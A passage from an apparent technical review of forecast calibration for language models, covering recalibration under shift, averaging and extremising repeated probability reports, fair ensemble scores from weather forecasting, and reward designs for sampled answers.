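A correction that works on one set of questions may fail on another, because the same vote share can come from different kinds of question. Suppose a vote share of 90 percent occurs both on familiar facts, where the top answer is right 95 percent of the time, and on common misconceptions, where it is right 20 percent of the time. If 80 percent of the labelled questions with that share concern familiar facts, recalibration gives a confidence of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80. If only 40 percent of new questions with that share concern familiar facts, the true accuracy is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.50. The corrected confidence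 is then 30 percentage points too high, although only the mix of questions has changed.

Studies of other confidence scores have found similar problems. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) recalibrated the probabilities that models assigned to the words in their answers to mathematics questions. Recalibrating with as few as 50 labelled examples helped substantially, but how well a correction carried over to another dataset or model depended on the direction of the transfer.

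*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) fitted isotonic regression to a learned score on 12,440 labelled answers and applied it to 2,619 harder mathematics problems. The correction lowered the average squared loss overall but raised it by about 0.005 in prealgebra. In the same tests, adapting another correction to the harder problems lowered Qwen's highest confidence from just above 0.900 to just below it. With a threshold of 0.90 for accepting answers without review, this small shift reduced the share accepted from 73 percent to zero.

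Labelled questions from the new source can be used to test whether a correction still holds. With fifty questions that have similar vote shares, an accuracy near one half has a standard error of seven percentage points. That is probably precise enough to detect the 30-point error in the example, but not a small one.

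## Averaging repeated probability reports

A vote share doesn't reflect how sure the model was of each answer. If the model states a probability every time, a user can average those probabilities instead. The average is a good confidence when the reports share the same information and differ only by noise, because averaging removes the noise, but it is too cautious when the reports rest on different information.

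### Averaging out noise

Take m reports r₁, …, r_m of the probability that an event will happen, with mean r̄, and let z be 1 if it happens and 0 if not. Whatever the outcome,

average of (rᵢ − z)² = (r̄ − z)² + average of (rᵢ − r̄)².

The Brier loss of the mean report is therefore lower than the average loss of the individual reports, and the difference equals the variance of the reports. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a technical report on a language-model forecasting system, gives the example of a forecaster who reports 0 or 100 percent with equal probability. This forecaster's average loss is 0.5, while a constant report of 50 percent has a loss of 0.25.

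If the runs are independent and each has variance v, the expected loss from averaging m runs is v/m higher than from averaging an unlimited number. Averaging ten runs therefore removes nine tenths of the loss that noise adds to a single run, but it does not reduce an error that all the runs share.

Noise can also bias the mean, because probabilities can't go beyond 0 or 1. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain that random error near the ends of the scale tends to push the average towards 0.5. For example, suppose a forecaster's underlying view is 0.95, and three reports have log odds shifted by -2, 0 and +2. The reports are then 0.72, 0.95 and 0.993. Their mean is 0.89, but their median is 0.95, as is the average of their log odds converted back to a probability.

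This may be why the median did better than the mean in a public survey that Alur and colleagues use for comparison. On 498 questions, the median of about 49 people's forecasts had a Brier loss of 0.145, compared with 0.159 for the mean. For superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, the two losses were nearly equal, at 0.111 and 0.112.

### Combining different information

Suppose an event has an even prior chance, and two forecasters each have an independent signal that is right 80 percent of the time. Both signals point to "yes", so both forecasters honestly report 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1. Because the signals are independent, their odds multiply to 16 to 1, or a probability of 16/17 ≈ 0.94, but the average of the two reports is 0.8.

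Over many such events, one forecaster's reports have an expected Brier loss of 0.160, and the average of both has 0.131. Multiplying the odds lowers the loss to 0.118. Averaging therefore improves on either forecaster alone, but it does not account for the signals confirming each other.

With an uneven prior, only the change from the prior counts as evidence. If an event had a 90 percent chance beforehand and two independent signals would each lower it to 80 percent on their own, the correct combined odds are 9 × (4/9)² = 16/9, a probability of 0.64, which is closer to 1/2 than either report.

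### Why an average of calibrated reports is not calibrated

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is never calibrated if at least two distinct forecasts have positive weight. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning its probabilities are not spread out enough.

A short calculation shows why. Let the weights wᵢ be positive and sum to 1, and let r̄ now be the weighted average. If each forecaster is calibrated, the expected value of rᵢz over many cases equals that of rᵢ². Adding up over the forecasters gives

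E[r̄(z − r̄)] = E[Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)²].

If the average were calibrated, the left side would be zero. But the right side is the average disagreement between the forecasters, which is positive unless they always agree. Events therefore tend to happen more often than a high average indicates and less often than a low one indicates.

In the example with two signals and an even prior, the average is 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and the matching frequencies are 0.94, 0.5 and 0.06. Multiplying the average's distance from 1/2 by 25/17, or about 1.47, gives the exact frequency in all three cases.

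The theorem requires each forecaster to be calibrated, and noisy runs usually aren't. Suppose every event has a true probability of 0.8 and each run gives 0.7 or 0.9 at random. Events that a run rates at 0.9 happen only 80 percent of the time, so each run is miscalibrated, but the average over many runs is calibrated. Moving that average further from 0.5 would make it less accurate.

### How far to push the average

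Moving an average towards 0 or 1 is called extremising. Ranjan and Gneiting pass the weighted average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, whose two parameters they fit to past outcomes. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) points out that the average stays the same when both parameters are 1. When both are 2, an average of 0.8 becomes 0.896.

A simpler method multiplies the log odds of the average by a constant d, which turns a probability r into

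rᵈ / (rᵈ + (1 − r)ᵈ).

For the two independent signals, d = 2 turns 0.8 into 0.94. Using d = √3 gives 0.917, and the expected loss over many such events is 0.1180, almost the lowest possible. But if both forecasters had seen the same signal, 0.8 would already be correct, and adjusting it with d = √3 would add 0.014 to the expected loss.

The right amount of extremising therefore depends on how much information the forecasters share. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, model forecasters as having partly overlapping information. They find that the average of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremising. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) distinguishes close collaborators, whose average needs little adjustment, from widely different sources, whose average needs a lot. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event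 Forecasts* (2017) also considers when to move an average towards the middle, which makes sense if the forecasters are overconfident enough.

Alur and colleagues take the value √3 from *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021). According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis that includes this work, the result assumes that each further signal adds less than the last. Under a version of that condition, moving the average away from the prior by a constant factor gives a substantially better guarantee than is possible without knowing the prior.

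Forecasting systems often push forecasts away from 1/2 instead, which can reverse what a forecast means. If 28 percent of the questions in a set resolve to "yes", a forecast of 0.35 implies that an event is more likely than usual. With d = √3, the forecast becomes 0.25, which implies that the event is less likely than usual.

### Averaging probabilities or voting on answers

Averaging the reports and then taking the top answer can give a different result from taking each run's top answer and then voting, because a vote ignores how confident each run was. As *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) notes, probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 give the same yes-or-no prediction with very different confidence.

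Suppose three runs give "yes" probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05. The vote is 2–1 for "yes", but the average is 0.38, so the top answer after averaging is "no", with a confidence of 0.62. The median is 0.55, which gives the same answer as the vote. The median and the vote always agree on yes-or-no questions when the number of runs is odd and no report is exactly 1/2.

Which method is better depends on what happened in the third run. If it misread the question, the vote and the median limit the effect of its error. If it found a decisive news story that the others missed, even the average gives it too little weight. With an even prior and independent evidence, the combined probability of "yes" would be only 7 percent.

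With three or more answers, the average can favour an answer that got no votes. If one run gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and another gives 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50, the vote is tied between A and C. The average gives B 0.45 and the others 0.275 each. If each run is equally likely to be the one with the correct probabilities, B is the best choice by a wide margin.

The averaging must cover the probability of every answer, not only each run's confidence in its top answer. If one run says "yes" with confidence 0.6 and another says "no" with confidence 0.6, averaging the two confidences gives 0.6, but averaging the probabilities of each answer gives 0.5 for both "yes" and "no".

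Choosing the top answer after averaging also biases its confidence upward, as it does with vote shares. If two answers each have a true probability of 0.5 and each run gives the first one 0.4 or 0.6 at random, the top answer's confidence is always 0.6 after one run and averages 0.55 after two. More runs reduce the bias, but extremising increases what remains.

### Scoring before or after aggregation

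Under a proper loss, a forecaster does best by reporting his true belief if the scorer applies the loss directly to his report. If the scorer applies it to a transformed aggregate instead, the forecaster does best by choosing the report that makes the aggregate match his belief.

Suppose two forecasters have the same information about an event with a prior probability of 0.5, and both believe its probability is now 0.8. The system wrongly treats their information as independent and multiplies their odds. The second forecaster reports 0.8, and the first considers three possible reports.

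| First forecaster's report | Aggregate | Expected Brier loss of his report | Expected Brier loss of the aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (honest) | 0.94 | 0.160 | 0.180 |
| 0.667 | 0.89 | 0.178 | 0.168 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.250 | 0.160 |

A forecaster scored on the aggregate should report 0.5, which reveals nothing, because that exactly cancels the unwanted shift in the aggregate. The same applies to a language model if training rewards it for the aggregate of two of its own runs. Reporting 0.667 (odds of 2 to 1) in both runs gives combined odds of 4 to 1, so the reward would favour understated confidence in every run.

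Scoring the plain average still rewards misreporting if the information is independent. In the earlier example with two signals, a forecaster who sees a "yes" signal and is scored on the plain average should report 0.992 instead of 0.8. This makes the average more extreme and lowers its expected loss from 0.131 to 0.122. If the system multiplies the odds instead, honesty is optimal in that example because the aggregate is the true posterior. A scorer who can't be sure of the right transformation should score the raw reports.

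*Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) takes this approach with two forecasters. It asks each for a forecast and for a guess at the other's forecast, and uses proper scoring rules to reward honesty about both. The aggregator can then combine the answers however it likes, as long as the forecasters' payments don't depend on the result. (Contests create a separate incentive, since a forecaster who believes 0.8 may gain by reporting more, as *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) shows.)

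Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) also score each run on its own report in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, sampling eight forecasts per question. On 965 other questions, with five forecasts each, the average Brier loss fell from 0.186 before training to 0.165 after training with either the Brier or the logarithmic score, and to 0.173 with a score that concentrates on probabilities near 1/2. All the scores they tried are strictly proper, so these differences come from how training proceeds, not from what it rewards in the limit.

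### Forecasting systems that combine runs

The AIA Forecaster runs ten agents on each question, and each agent searches the news independently and reports a probability. A supervisor agent then looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. The supervisor's forecast replaces the mean of the ten probabilities only if the supervisor has high confidence in the change. Finally, the system extremises the result with d = √3. Alur and colleagues compared ways of combining the ten runs on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark built from prediction markets and public datasets.

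| Method | Brier loss |
|---|---|
| One run, picked at random | 0.1182 |
| Model picks the best of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| Model merges the forecasts without searching | 0.1168 |
| Mean | 0.1140 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| Supervisor with further searches | 0.1125 |
| Mean, extremised with d = √3 | 0.1076 |

A model that reads only the forecasts does worse than the plain mean, apparently because it gives outliers too much weight. Averaging lowers the loss by 0.0042, which implies that a single run typically differs from the model's average forecast by about seven percentage points. Averaging unlimited runs would lower the loss by only about another 0.0005.

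Extremising helped more than averaging, though probably for a different reason than the theorem gives. Alur and colleagues argue that language models hedge, for example by saying 0.6 when 0.85 would be right. If so, the adjustment mainly corrects a bias that every run shares, and its size has little to do with how much information the runs have in common. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that the factor is an extra number for researchers to choose. Alur and colleagues fixed their factor in advance, although a factor of 2.27 would have scored better. When they instead fitted it on a different benchmark, the loss was 0.1104, so nearly half of the gain disappeared.

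The complete system and the extremised mean both have a loss of 0.1076, so these figures don't show that the supervisor still helps after extremising. The superforecasters' median has a loss of 0.1110, which is not significantly different.

The hedging correction doesn't improve every model's forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 access to news searches and tested it on 1,587 later ForecastBench questions, weighting market and dataset questions equally. A single run had a Brier loss of 0.1517. Averaging ten runs lowered the loss to 0.1417, but extremising a single run with d = √3 raised it to 0.1542. This may partly be because extremising also amplifies noise, and these runs were noisier, typically differing from their average by 10 or 11 points. The prompt also warned the model against overconfidence, which may have left less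 hedging to correct.

Averaging also made the forecasts more consistent. The probabilities that an event will happen and that it won't should sum to 1, but the sum was typically off by about 22 percentage points in single runs and about 11 when using the mean of ten runs.

Yuan and colleagues' method trains a smaller model to read the forecasts and written reasoning for a group of related questions and revise the forecasts together. Its loss was 0.1375, lower than the ten-run mean's, but not significantly. Without the reasoning, the improvement over a single run shrank from 9.3 to 2.7 percent, so the reasoning seems to contain useful information that the probabilities leave out. When the model read ten runs on the same question rather than a group of related questions, the improvement was 8.9 percent.

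Using different models doesn't guarantee different information. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches as home win, draw or away win. Their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943, and averaging them with equal weights gave a Brier loss only 0.0047 below the models' mean loss. That gain equals the variance of the models' probabilities, summed over the three outcomes, so the models typically differed from their mean by about four percentage points per outcome.

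Fitted weights can improve the combined forecast of a well-chosen pair. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 language-model forecasters in 16 groups, each with more than 1,000 shared ForecastBench questions. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest one when their reports were combined in a weighted sum fitted on separate data. The weights didn't have to sum to 1, so the fit could also correct the scale of the forecasts, but recalibrating single models didn't generally explain the gains. Each group had about 70 pairs on average, so the result doesn't show that a typical pair beats the best model. Adding more models didn't consistently help.

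Market prices are a more independent source. On 1,610 forecasts about actively traded markets, the AIA Forecaster had a loss of 0.126, the market price had a loss of 0.111, and a weighted average with about a third of the weight on the system had a loss of 0.106. But on 76 easier market questions, the fitted combination had a loss of 0.079, slightly worse than the system's 0.075, while the market's loss was 0.097.

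## Scoring a model through the answers it samples

A scorer who knows the outcome can treat the share of a language model's draws that are "yes" as its stated probability and apply the Brier loss to it. Training can then lower the loss only by changing the answer distribution. Sampling is honest if the model answers "yes" exactly as often as "yes" is right. With a limited number of draws, the Brier loss favours a more one-sided distribution than honest sampling would give.

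### Why the share of draws favours overconfidence

Take a yes-or-no question. Let t be the true probability of "yes", p the probability that a draw says "yes", and f the share of "yes" among m draws. Let z be 1 if "yes" turns out right and 0 if not. If the draws are independent of each other and of the outcome, f has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/m, while z has mean t and variance t(1 − t). The variances add, so

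E[(f − z)²] = (p − t)² + t(1 − t) + p(1 − p)/m.

The first two terms are the expected Brier loss of a stated probability p. The third comes from noise in the vote, and it falls to zero if the model always gives the same answer. Setting the derivative, 2(p − t) + (1 − 2p)/m, to zero gives the best sampling probability for two or more draws:

p = (mt − ½)/(m − 1) = ½ + (t − ½) × m/(m − 1).

If this value is below 0, the best p is 0, and if it is above 1, the best p is 1. The best policy therefore exaggerates the distance between t and one half. It doubles that distance with two draws and increases it by a ninth with ten.

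| Draws | Best p when t = 0.7 | Expected loss at best p | Expected loss at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.295 | 0.315 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.259 | 0.263 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.2306 | 0.2310 |
| Unlimited | 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

With m draws, the gain from exaggerating is (t − ½)²/(m(m − 1)) as long as the best p is between 0 and 1, so it shrinks quickly as draws are added. But the best policy is to answer "yes" every time once t reaches 0.75 with two draws, or 0.95 with ten.

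The same thing happens with several answers. In the tournament, the teams' chances are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The best answer distribution for two draws is about 0.53, 0.33, 0.13 and 0, so a model trained this way would never name the weakest team.

With one draw, the p² terms cancel and the expected loss becomes t + p(1 − 2t), which is the probability that the draw is wrong. Scoring a single draw is therefore the same as rewarding accuracy, and the best policy is always to give the more likely answer. At t = ½ the expected loss is ½ for every p, but at t = 0.51 the best p is 1. With two draws, p = ½ is the only best policy at t = ½, and the best p at t = 0.51 is 0.52.

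### Fair scores

Weather forecasters faced this problem because they often forecast with an ensemble, a set of model runs that start from slightly different conditions. If 14 of 20 runs produce rain, the natural forecast is 70 percent. *On the effect of ensemble size* (Ferro, Richardson and Weigel, 2008) collects several results on how the number of runs affects the score, including the extra term p(1 − p)/m.

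This term can make a skilful ensemble look useless. Suppose the chance of rain is 60 percent on half of the days and 40 percent on the other half. A forecaster who always says 50 percent has an expected loss of 0.25. An ensemble of m independent runs, each predicting rain with that day's true probability, has an expected loss of 0.24 + 0.24/m, so it needs more than 24 runs to do better.

The remedy is to subtract an estimate of the extra term. The average value of f(1 − f) is p(1 − p)(m − 1)/m, so f(1 − f)/(m − 1) is an unbiased estimate of p(1 − p)/m. The corrected loss is

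(f − z)² − f(1 − f)/(m − 1),

and its expected value is (p − t)² + t(1 − t). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero only at p = t. Honest sampling is therefore the unique best policy for any number of draws from two upwards.

In *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, Ferro (2014) calls a score fair if its expected value is best when the draws come from the same distribution as the outcome. He proves that the corrected Brier loss is fair and describes a wider class of fair scores for yes-or-no events.

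With two draws, the corrected loss is 1 if both are wrong and 0 otherwise, so one right and one wrong draw score as well as two right ones. At t = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for honest sampling (p = 0.7), 0.25 for p = 0.9 and 0.30 for p = 1. Ferro shows that any fair score in this class must give no penalty for a single wrong draw among m. Otherwise, a model could improve its score on a rare event by never predicting it.

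No correction works for a single draw, because no score that uses only the sampled answer and the outcome can single out p = t. The expected loss is an average of the expected losses for "yes" and "no", weighted by p and 1 − p. It is therefore lowest when the model always gives the answer with the lower expected loss, and if the two losses are equal, every p does equally well.

The correction also requires independent draws, such as separate runs of a language model at fixed settings. Several answers listed in one response are not independent. If every draw copies the first, f is always 0 or 1, the correction is always zero, and the score is the same as for a single draw. Ferro gives an adjusted correction for draws with a known, constant correlation, but proves that some other kinds of dependence allow no useful fair score.

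Whether to correct the loss depends on what the scorer wants to evaluate. *Ensemble forecasts*, from the documentation of the forecasting package scoringrules, explains that the package scores the draws without correction by default because people usually have to make decisions from those draws alone. Someone who sees only the share of "yes" in two draws gets a lower average Brier loss from a model with p = 0.9 than from one with p = 0.7. The corrected, or fair, loss is the right one for judging or training the answer distribution itself.

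Noise from draws can also enter through the outcome. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses scoring a stated confidence against a model's accuracy on a question, measured from k draws. The score then contains the same kind of term, but here it depends only on the measured accuracy. Subtracting it shifts every method's score equally, so the ranking doesn't change. Ferro's correction can change the ranking because it depends on the forecast.

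### Fair scores in weather forecasting

For quantities such as temperature, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier loss over every possible threshold. Without a correction, it too favours overconfident ensembles. If the outcome has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, Ferro finds that the best-scoring ensemble has a standard deviation of 0.38 with two runs, 0.63 with four and 0.79 with eight.

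In a comparison of two seasonal rainfall forecasts, the correction lowered their scores by only about 5 percent and usually left their order unchanged. The bias matters more in training, where the system can adapt to it. The bias also depends on the score. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) shows that without a correction, different proper scores can favour quite different kinds of wrong ensemble.

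Researchers now use fair scores to train weather models. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang and Alexe (2024) present a machine-learning model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, trained with an "almost fair" CRPS as its loss. For medium-range forecasts, it beat the centre's physics-based ensemble on most variables and lead times.

The loss is only almost fair because the fully fair CRPS can leave a wrong run unpenalized, much as Ferro's yes-or-no scores can leave a wrong draw unpenalized. If all the other runs match the observation exactly, the remaining run can take any value without worsening the score. To prevent this, *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025) uses a mixture of 95 percent fair and 5 percent ordinary CRPS. It also notes that the fair score allows training with as few as two runs.

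Researchers also use fair scores for evaluation. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) reports the fair Brier score and fair CRPS so that ensembles of different sizes can be compared. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) warns that the fair CRPS stops being fair if the runs are not independent, which can happen when a later processing step adjusts them together.

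### Why rewarding right answers removes variety

Suppose a model gives answer k with probability pₖ, and let tₖ be how often that answer is right across questions the model can't tell apart. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward is Σ pₖtₖ. This is the one-draw case again, so the best policy puts all the probability on the answer most likely to be right.

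Suppose the top answer is right 70 percent of the time on one kind of question and 55 percent of the time on another. A fully trained model would give the top answer in every draw on both kinds, so the answer's vote share would be 100 percent. The vote share would overstate how often the answer is right, and it would no longer show which kind of question is harder.

Training reaches this point faster on some questions than on others. On a yes-or-no question, raising the log odds of "yes" raises the expected reward at a rate of p(1 − p)(2t − 1). For the same p, this rate is four times as large at t = 0.7 as at t = 0.55. A partly trained model's samples can therefore still agree more on easier questions, but nothing in the reward stops the drift towards unanimity.

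A reward for the stated confidence doesn't preserve variety in the answers either. The best policy under the confidence loss is also to name the most likely answer every time and to express doubt only through the stated number.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to suggest diagnoses from a patient's symptoms and then drew three answers per case. On average, 62 percent of the three answers were distinct after training for correctness alone, and 50 percent after training with the confidence loss. The figure would be 33 percent if all three answers always agreed. The paper didn't sample the untrained model in the same way, so these figures don't show how much variety the training removed.

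Their alternative trains the model to list three different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. This keeps the less likely answers visible, but the first answer was right in 43 percent of the diagnostic cases, compared with 55 percent for the model trained to give one answer and a confidence.

*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compares models before and after training with GRPO, a common method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. For one Qwen2.5 model, a measure of variety among correct solutions fell from 0.59 to 0.38 on GSM8K and also fell on the five other mathematics sets. The measure reflects different ways of reaching a right answer, and a vote on final answers does not distinguish between them.

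Less variety can also be an improvement. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that an overall drop in randomness may mean the model has stopped making certain errors, dropped redundant wording or lost useful ways of solving a problem. If a model learns to work out the answer, t itself rises towards 1, and unanimous draws then give a truthful confidence.

Direct measurements of calibration are mixed. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B for correctness and tested it on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, sampling eight answers per problem. During training, the model's average confidence rose and the paper's measure of overconfidence increased from 0.312 to 0.362.

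In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) found much smaller changes when they trained three models on HotpotQA without the supporting paragraphs. Averaged over four question sets, the calibration error of agreement-based confidence rose from 0.173 to 0.186 for Llama and from 0.201 to 0.206 for Mistral, and barely changed for Qwen.

On HotpotQA itself, Llama's calibration error fell from 0.295 to 0.257. But its accuracy rose from 19 to 31 percent, which should have reduced the error by more if confidence had stayed the same. If nearly all of the error was overconfidence, average confidence rose from about 0.48 to 0.56, which means the model's draws became more unanimous.

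### A fair reward for sampled answers

A fair score can also serve as a training reward for a language model. With several possible answers and two draws, the scorer gives one point for each right draw and subtracts one point if the draws match. The expected score is

2 Σ pₖtₖ − Σ pₖ²,

which equals Σ tₖ² minus the squared distance between p and t, so honest sampling is best. In the tournament, the expected score is 0.30 for honest sampling, 0.25 for naming the teams equally often and −0.20 for always naming A.

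*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses this score to evaluate a model that produces several words at a time and can't calculate the probability of a text. The paper also tested the score on ordinary language models during training and found that it closely tracked the usual logarithmic loss, with a correlation of −0.966.

One way to assign credit to each draw in training is to give it 1 if it is right and 0 if not, then subtract the share of the other draws that gave the same answer. On average, a draw with answer k gets tₖ − pₖ, where tₖ is the probability that k is right and pₖ is the probability that the model gives it. If "yes" is right 70 percent of the time but the model says it 90 percent of the time, "yes" gets −0.2 and "no" gets +0.2. Training therefore makes "no" more common until both credits are zero, at p = t.

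*this-that-model-1.0* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) uses this kind of credit, up to a constant factor, with 32 draws and one observed outcome per question. The model, from the company FLock.io, chooses from a fixed list of options. On 68 recorded questions, its Brier score was 0.042, compared with 0.133 for a commercial competitor. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two models differ in many other ways and the training also used a logarithmic loss.

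If a model can calculate the probability of its sampled answer, the trainer can subtract that probability instead of the share of other draws. One draw is then enough, because the reward uses this probability as well as the answer and the outcome. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes an open implementation of this reward and shows that, on average, it changes the model in the same direction as the Brier loss. When the right answer is known and the model can calculate the probability of every option, the paper's preferred method is to apply a proper loss directly, which has the same optimum without the sampling noise.

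*SanSi* (2026) compared the single-draw reward with ordinary supervised training in three pairs of runs. Calibration errors were 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064 with the reward, and 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 without it. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point in each pair.

These credits show the direction in which to change the model, but their average doesn't measure how good the model is. For a yes-or-no question, the average credit is (t − p)(2p − 1). At t = 0.7, this is zero for honest sampling (p = 0.7) and highest at p = 0.6, so a developer who picked the checkpoint with the highest average credit would get a model whose draws vary too much. The fair score is the right measure for choosing a checkpoint.

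Leaving each draw out of its own comparison is important. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, prove that including it adds a term that pushes the model towards fewer answers, as the uncorrected Brier loss does. They train models to sample from a distribution stated in the prompt, so the target is known and no outcome is involved. When the prompt said a coin should land heads with probability 0.005, a small Qwen model answered "heads" with probability 0.678 before training and 0.041 after.

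GRPO reintroduces part of the bias by subtracting the group's average reward from each draw's reward. Arabi and colleagues show that with 64 draws per prompt, this moves the best answer distribution by at most 0.016 in total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability).

### Rewarding agreement only when it is right

Yu and colleagues want agreement between draws to indicate correctness, so their method rewards agreement among right answers instead of penalising it. (Rewards for agreeing with other draws can also work without known answers, but here the right answer is known.) For draw j, let zⱼ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not, and let aⱼ be the share of the other draws that mean the same thing. The reward is

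zⱼ + λ[zⱼaⱼ + (1 − zⱼ)(1 − aⱼ)],

where the weight λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. Suppose five of eight draws give the right answer, the other three give the same wrong answer, and λ is 1. Each right draw gets 1 + 4/7, or about 1.57, and each wrong draw gets 1 − 2/7, or about 0.71. If the three wrong answers had all been different, each would have received 1.

After training, the method calculates a confidence from 16 draws. It groups them by meaning and computes the entropy of the group shares, which measures how spread out they are. The confidence is e to the power of minus the entropy. Unanimous draws give a confidence of 1, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.5. A 70 to 30 split gives 0.54, which is lower than the larger group's vote share of 0.7.

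The reward isn't truthful about probabilities. On a yes-or-no question, the part in square brackets equals the share of the other draws that are right, whichever answer draw j gives, so it adds no incentive beyond correctness. For open questions, the expected reward at λ = 1 works out as

1 + Σ pₖ²(2tₖ − 1).

The table compares three policies on a question whose two plausible answers have chances of 0.7 and 0.3, and on an open question with the tournament's chances.

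| Policy | Chances 0.7 and 0.3 | Chances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the likeliest answer | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| Sample honestly | 1.16 | 0.90 |
| Give a different wrong answer every time | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A perfectly optimised model would give the same answer in every sample when its best answer has more than a 50 percent chance of being correct, and would scatter its samples over wrong answers when the chance is lower. Its confidence would be near 1 or near 0, so it would show only whether the chance was above 50 percent.

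The experiments show part of this problem. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama with only the bracketed part of the reward, its accuracy on HotpotQA fell to about 3 percent within 2,000 examples. With the full reward, accuracy rose from 19 to 27 percent, compared with 31 percent for correctness-only training. So the model did not give up on hard questions, even though the optimum suggests it would.

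They trained each model on 10,000 questions, with eight draws per question, and tested it on HotpotQA and three other question sets. The table gives averages over the four sets. The ranking score is the chance that a question with at least half of its draws right gets a higher confidence than a question with fewer than half right.

| Model | Calibration error: untrained | Correctness reward | Semantic-level reward | Ranking score: untrained | Correctness reward | Semantic-level reward |
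|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.868 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

Average accuracy stayed within two percentage points of correctness-only training for all three models. The semantic-level reward gave lower average calibration errors than the confidence loss of Damani and colleagues, whose errors were between 0.163 and 0.199. That comparison uses 16 draws from one model but a single response from the other, and covers only short factual answers.

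The better ranking is probably more valuable than the lower calibration error, because labelled questions can correct calibration without retraining the model. Yu and colleagues also trained a classifier to estimate confidence from features of the draws. With this classifier, the untrained Llama's calibration error was 0.029, slightly lower than the 0.031 after semantic-level training. But training still raised the ranking score from 0.750 to 0.792, and the gains were larger for the other two models.

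## Rewards that compare samples or forecasters with one another

A reward can compare forecasters with one another and remain proper. If each forecaster receives the average Brier loss of the others minus his own, he does best by reporting his true probability, because he can't change the others' losses. Honest reporting can stop being the best strategy when forecasts are scored against other people's reports instead of the outcome, or when those reports change how much a given score is worth.

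### Agreement with the majority

When nobody knows the right answer, a scorer can reward each forecaster for agreeing with the majority, but each then does best by reporting the answer he expects to be most common. Suppose a forecaster is 90 percent sure that B is the answer to a trick question, but expects 70 percent of the others to say A and the rest to say B. In a large group, A will almost certainly be the majority answer, so he should say A. Asking for a probability doesn't fix this. If the scorer picks another forecaster at random and applies the Brier loss to whether that person said B, the first forecaster's best report for B is 0.3 rather than 0.9. Forecasters could also all get the full reward on every question by always naming the first option.

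Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use this reward to train language models on test questions without the correct answers, a method they call test-time reinforcement learning. For each question, they sample 64 responses and treat the most common answer as the label. They then train on 32 of the responses, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. In the code printed in the paper, a tie goes to whichever tied answer appeared first, because Python's counter lists equal counts in order of first appearance.

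Training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024 and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but its accuracy on GPQA fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent. Some gain was to be expected, because training a model to repeat its most common answer brings the accuracy of single responses up to that of the vote. On AIME, 37 percent of the majority labels were right at the start, close to the final accuracy. But on another set of competition problems, a smaller model's single responses ended more than 20 points above its original voting accuracy, so it must have learned more than to repeat its original majority answers.

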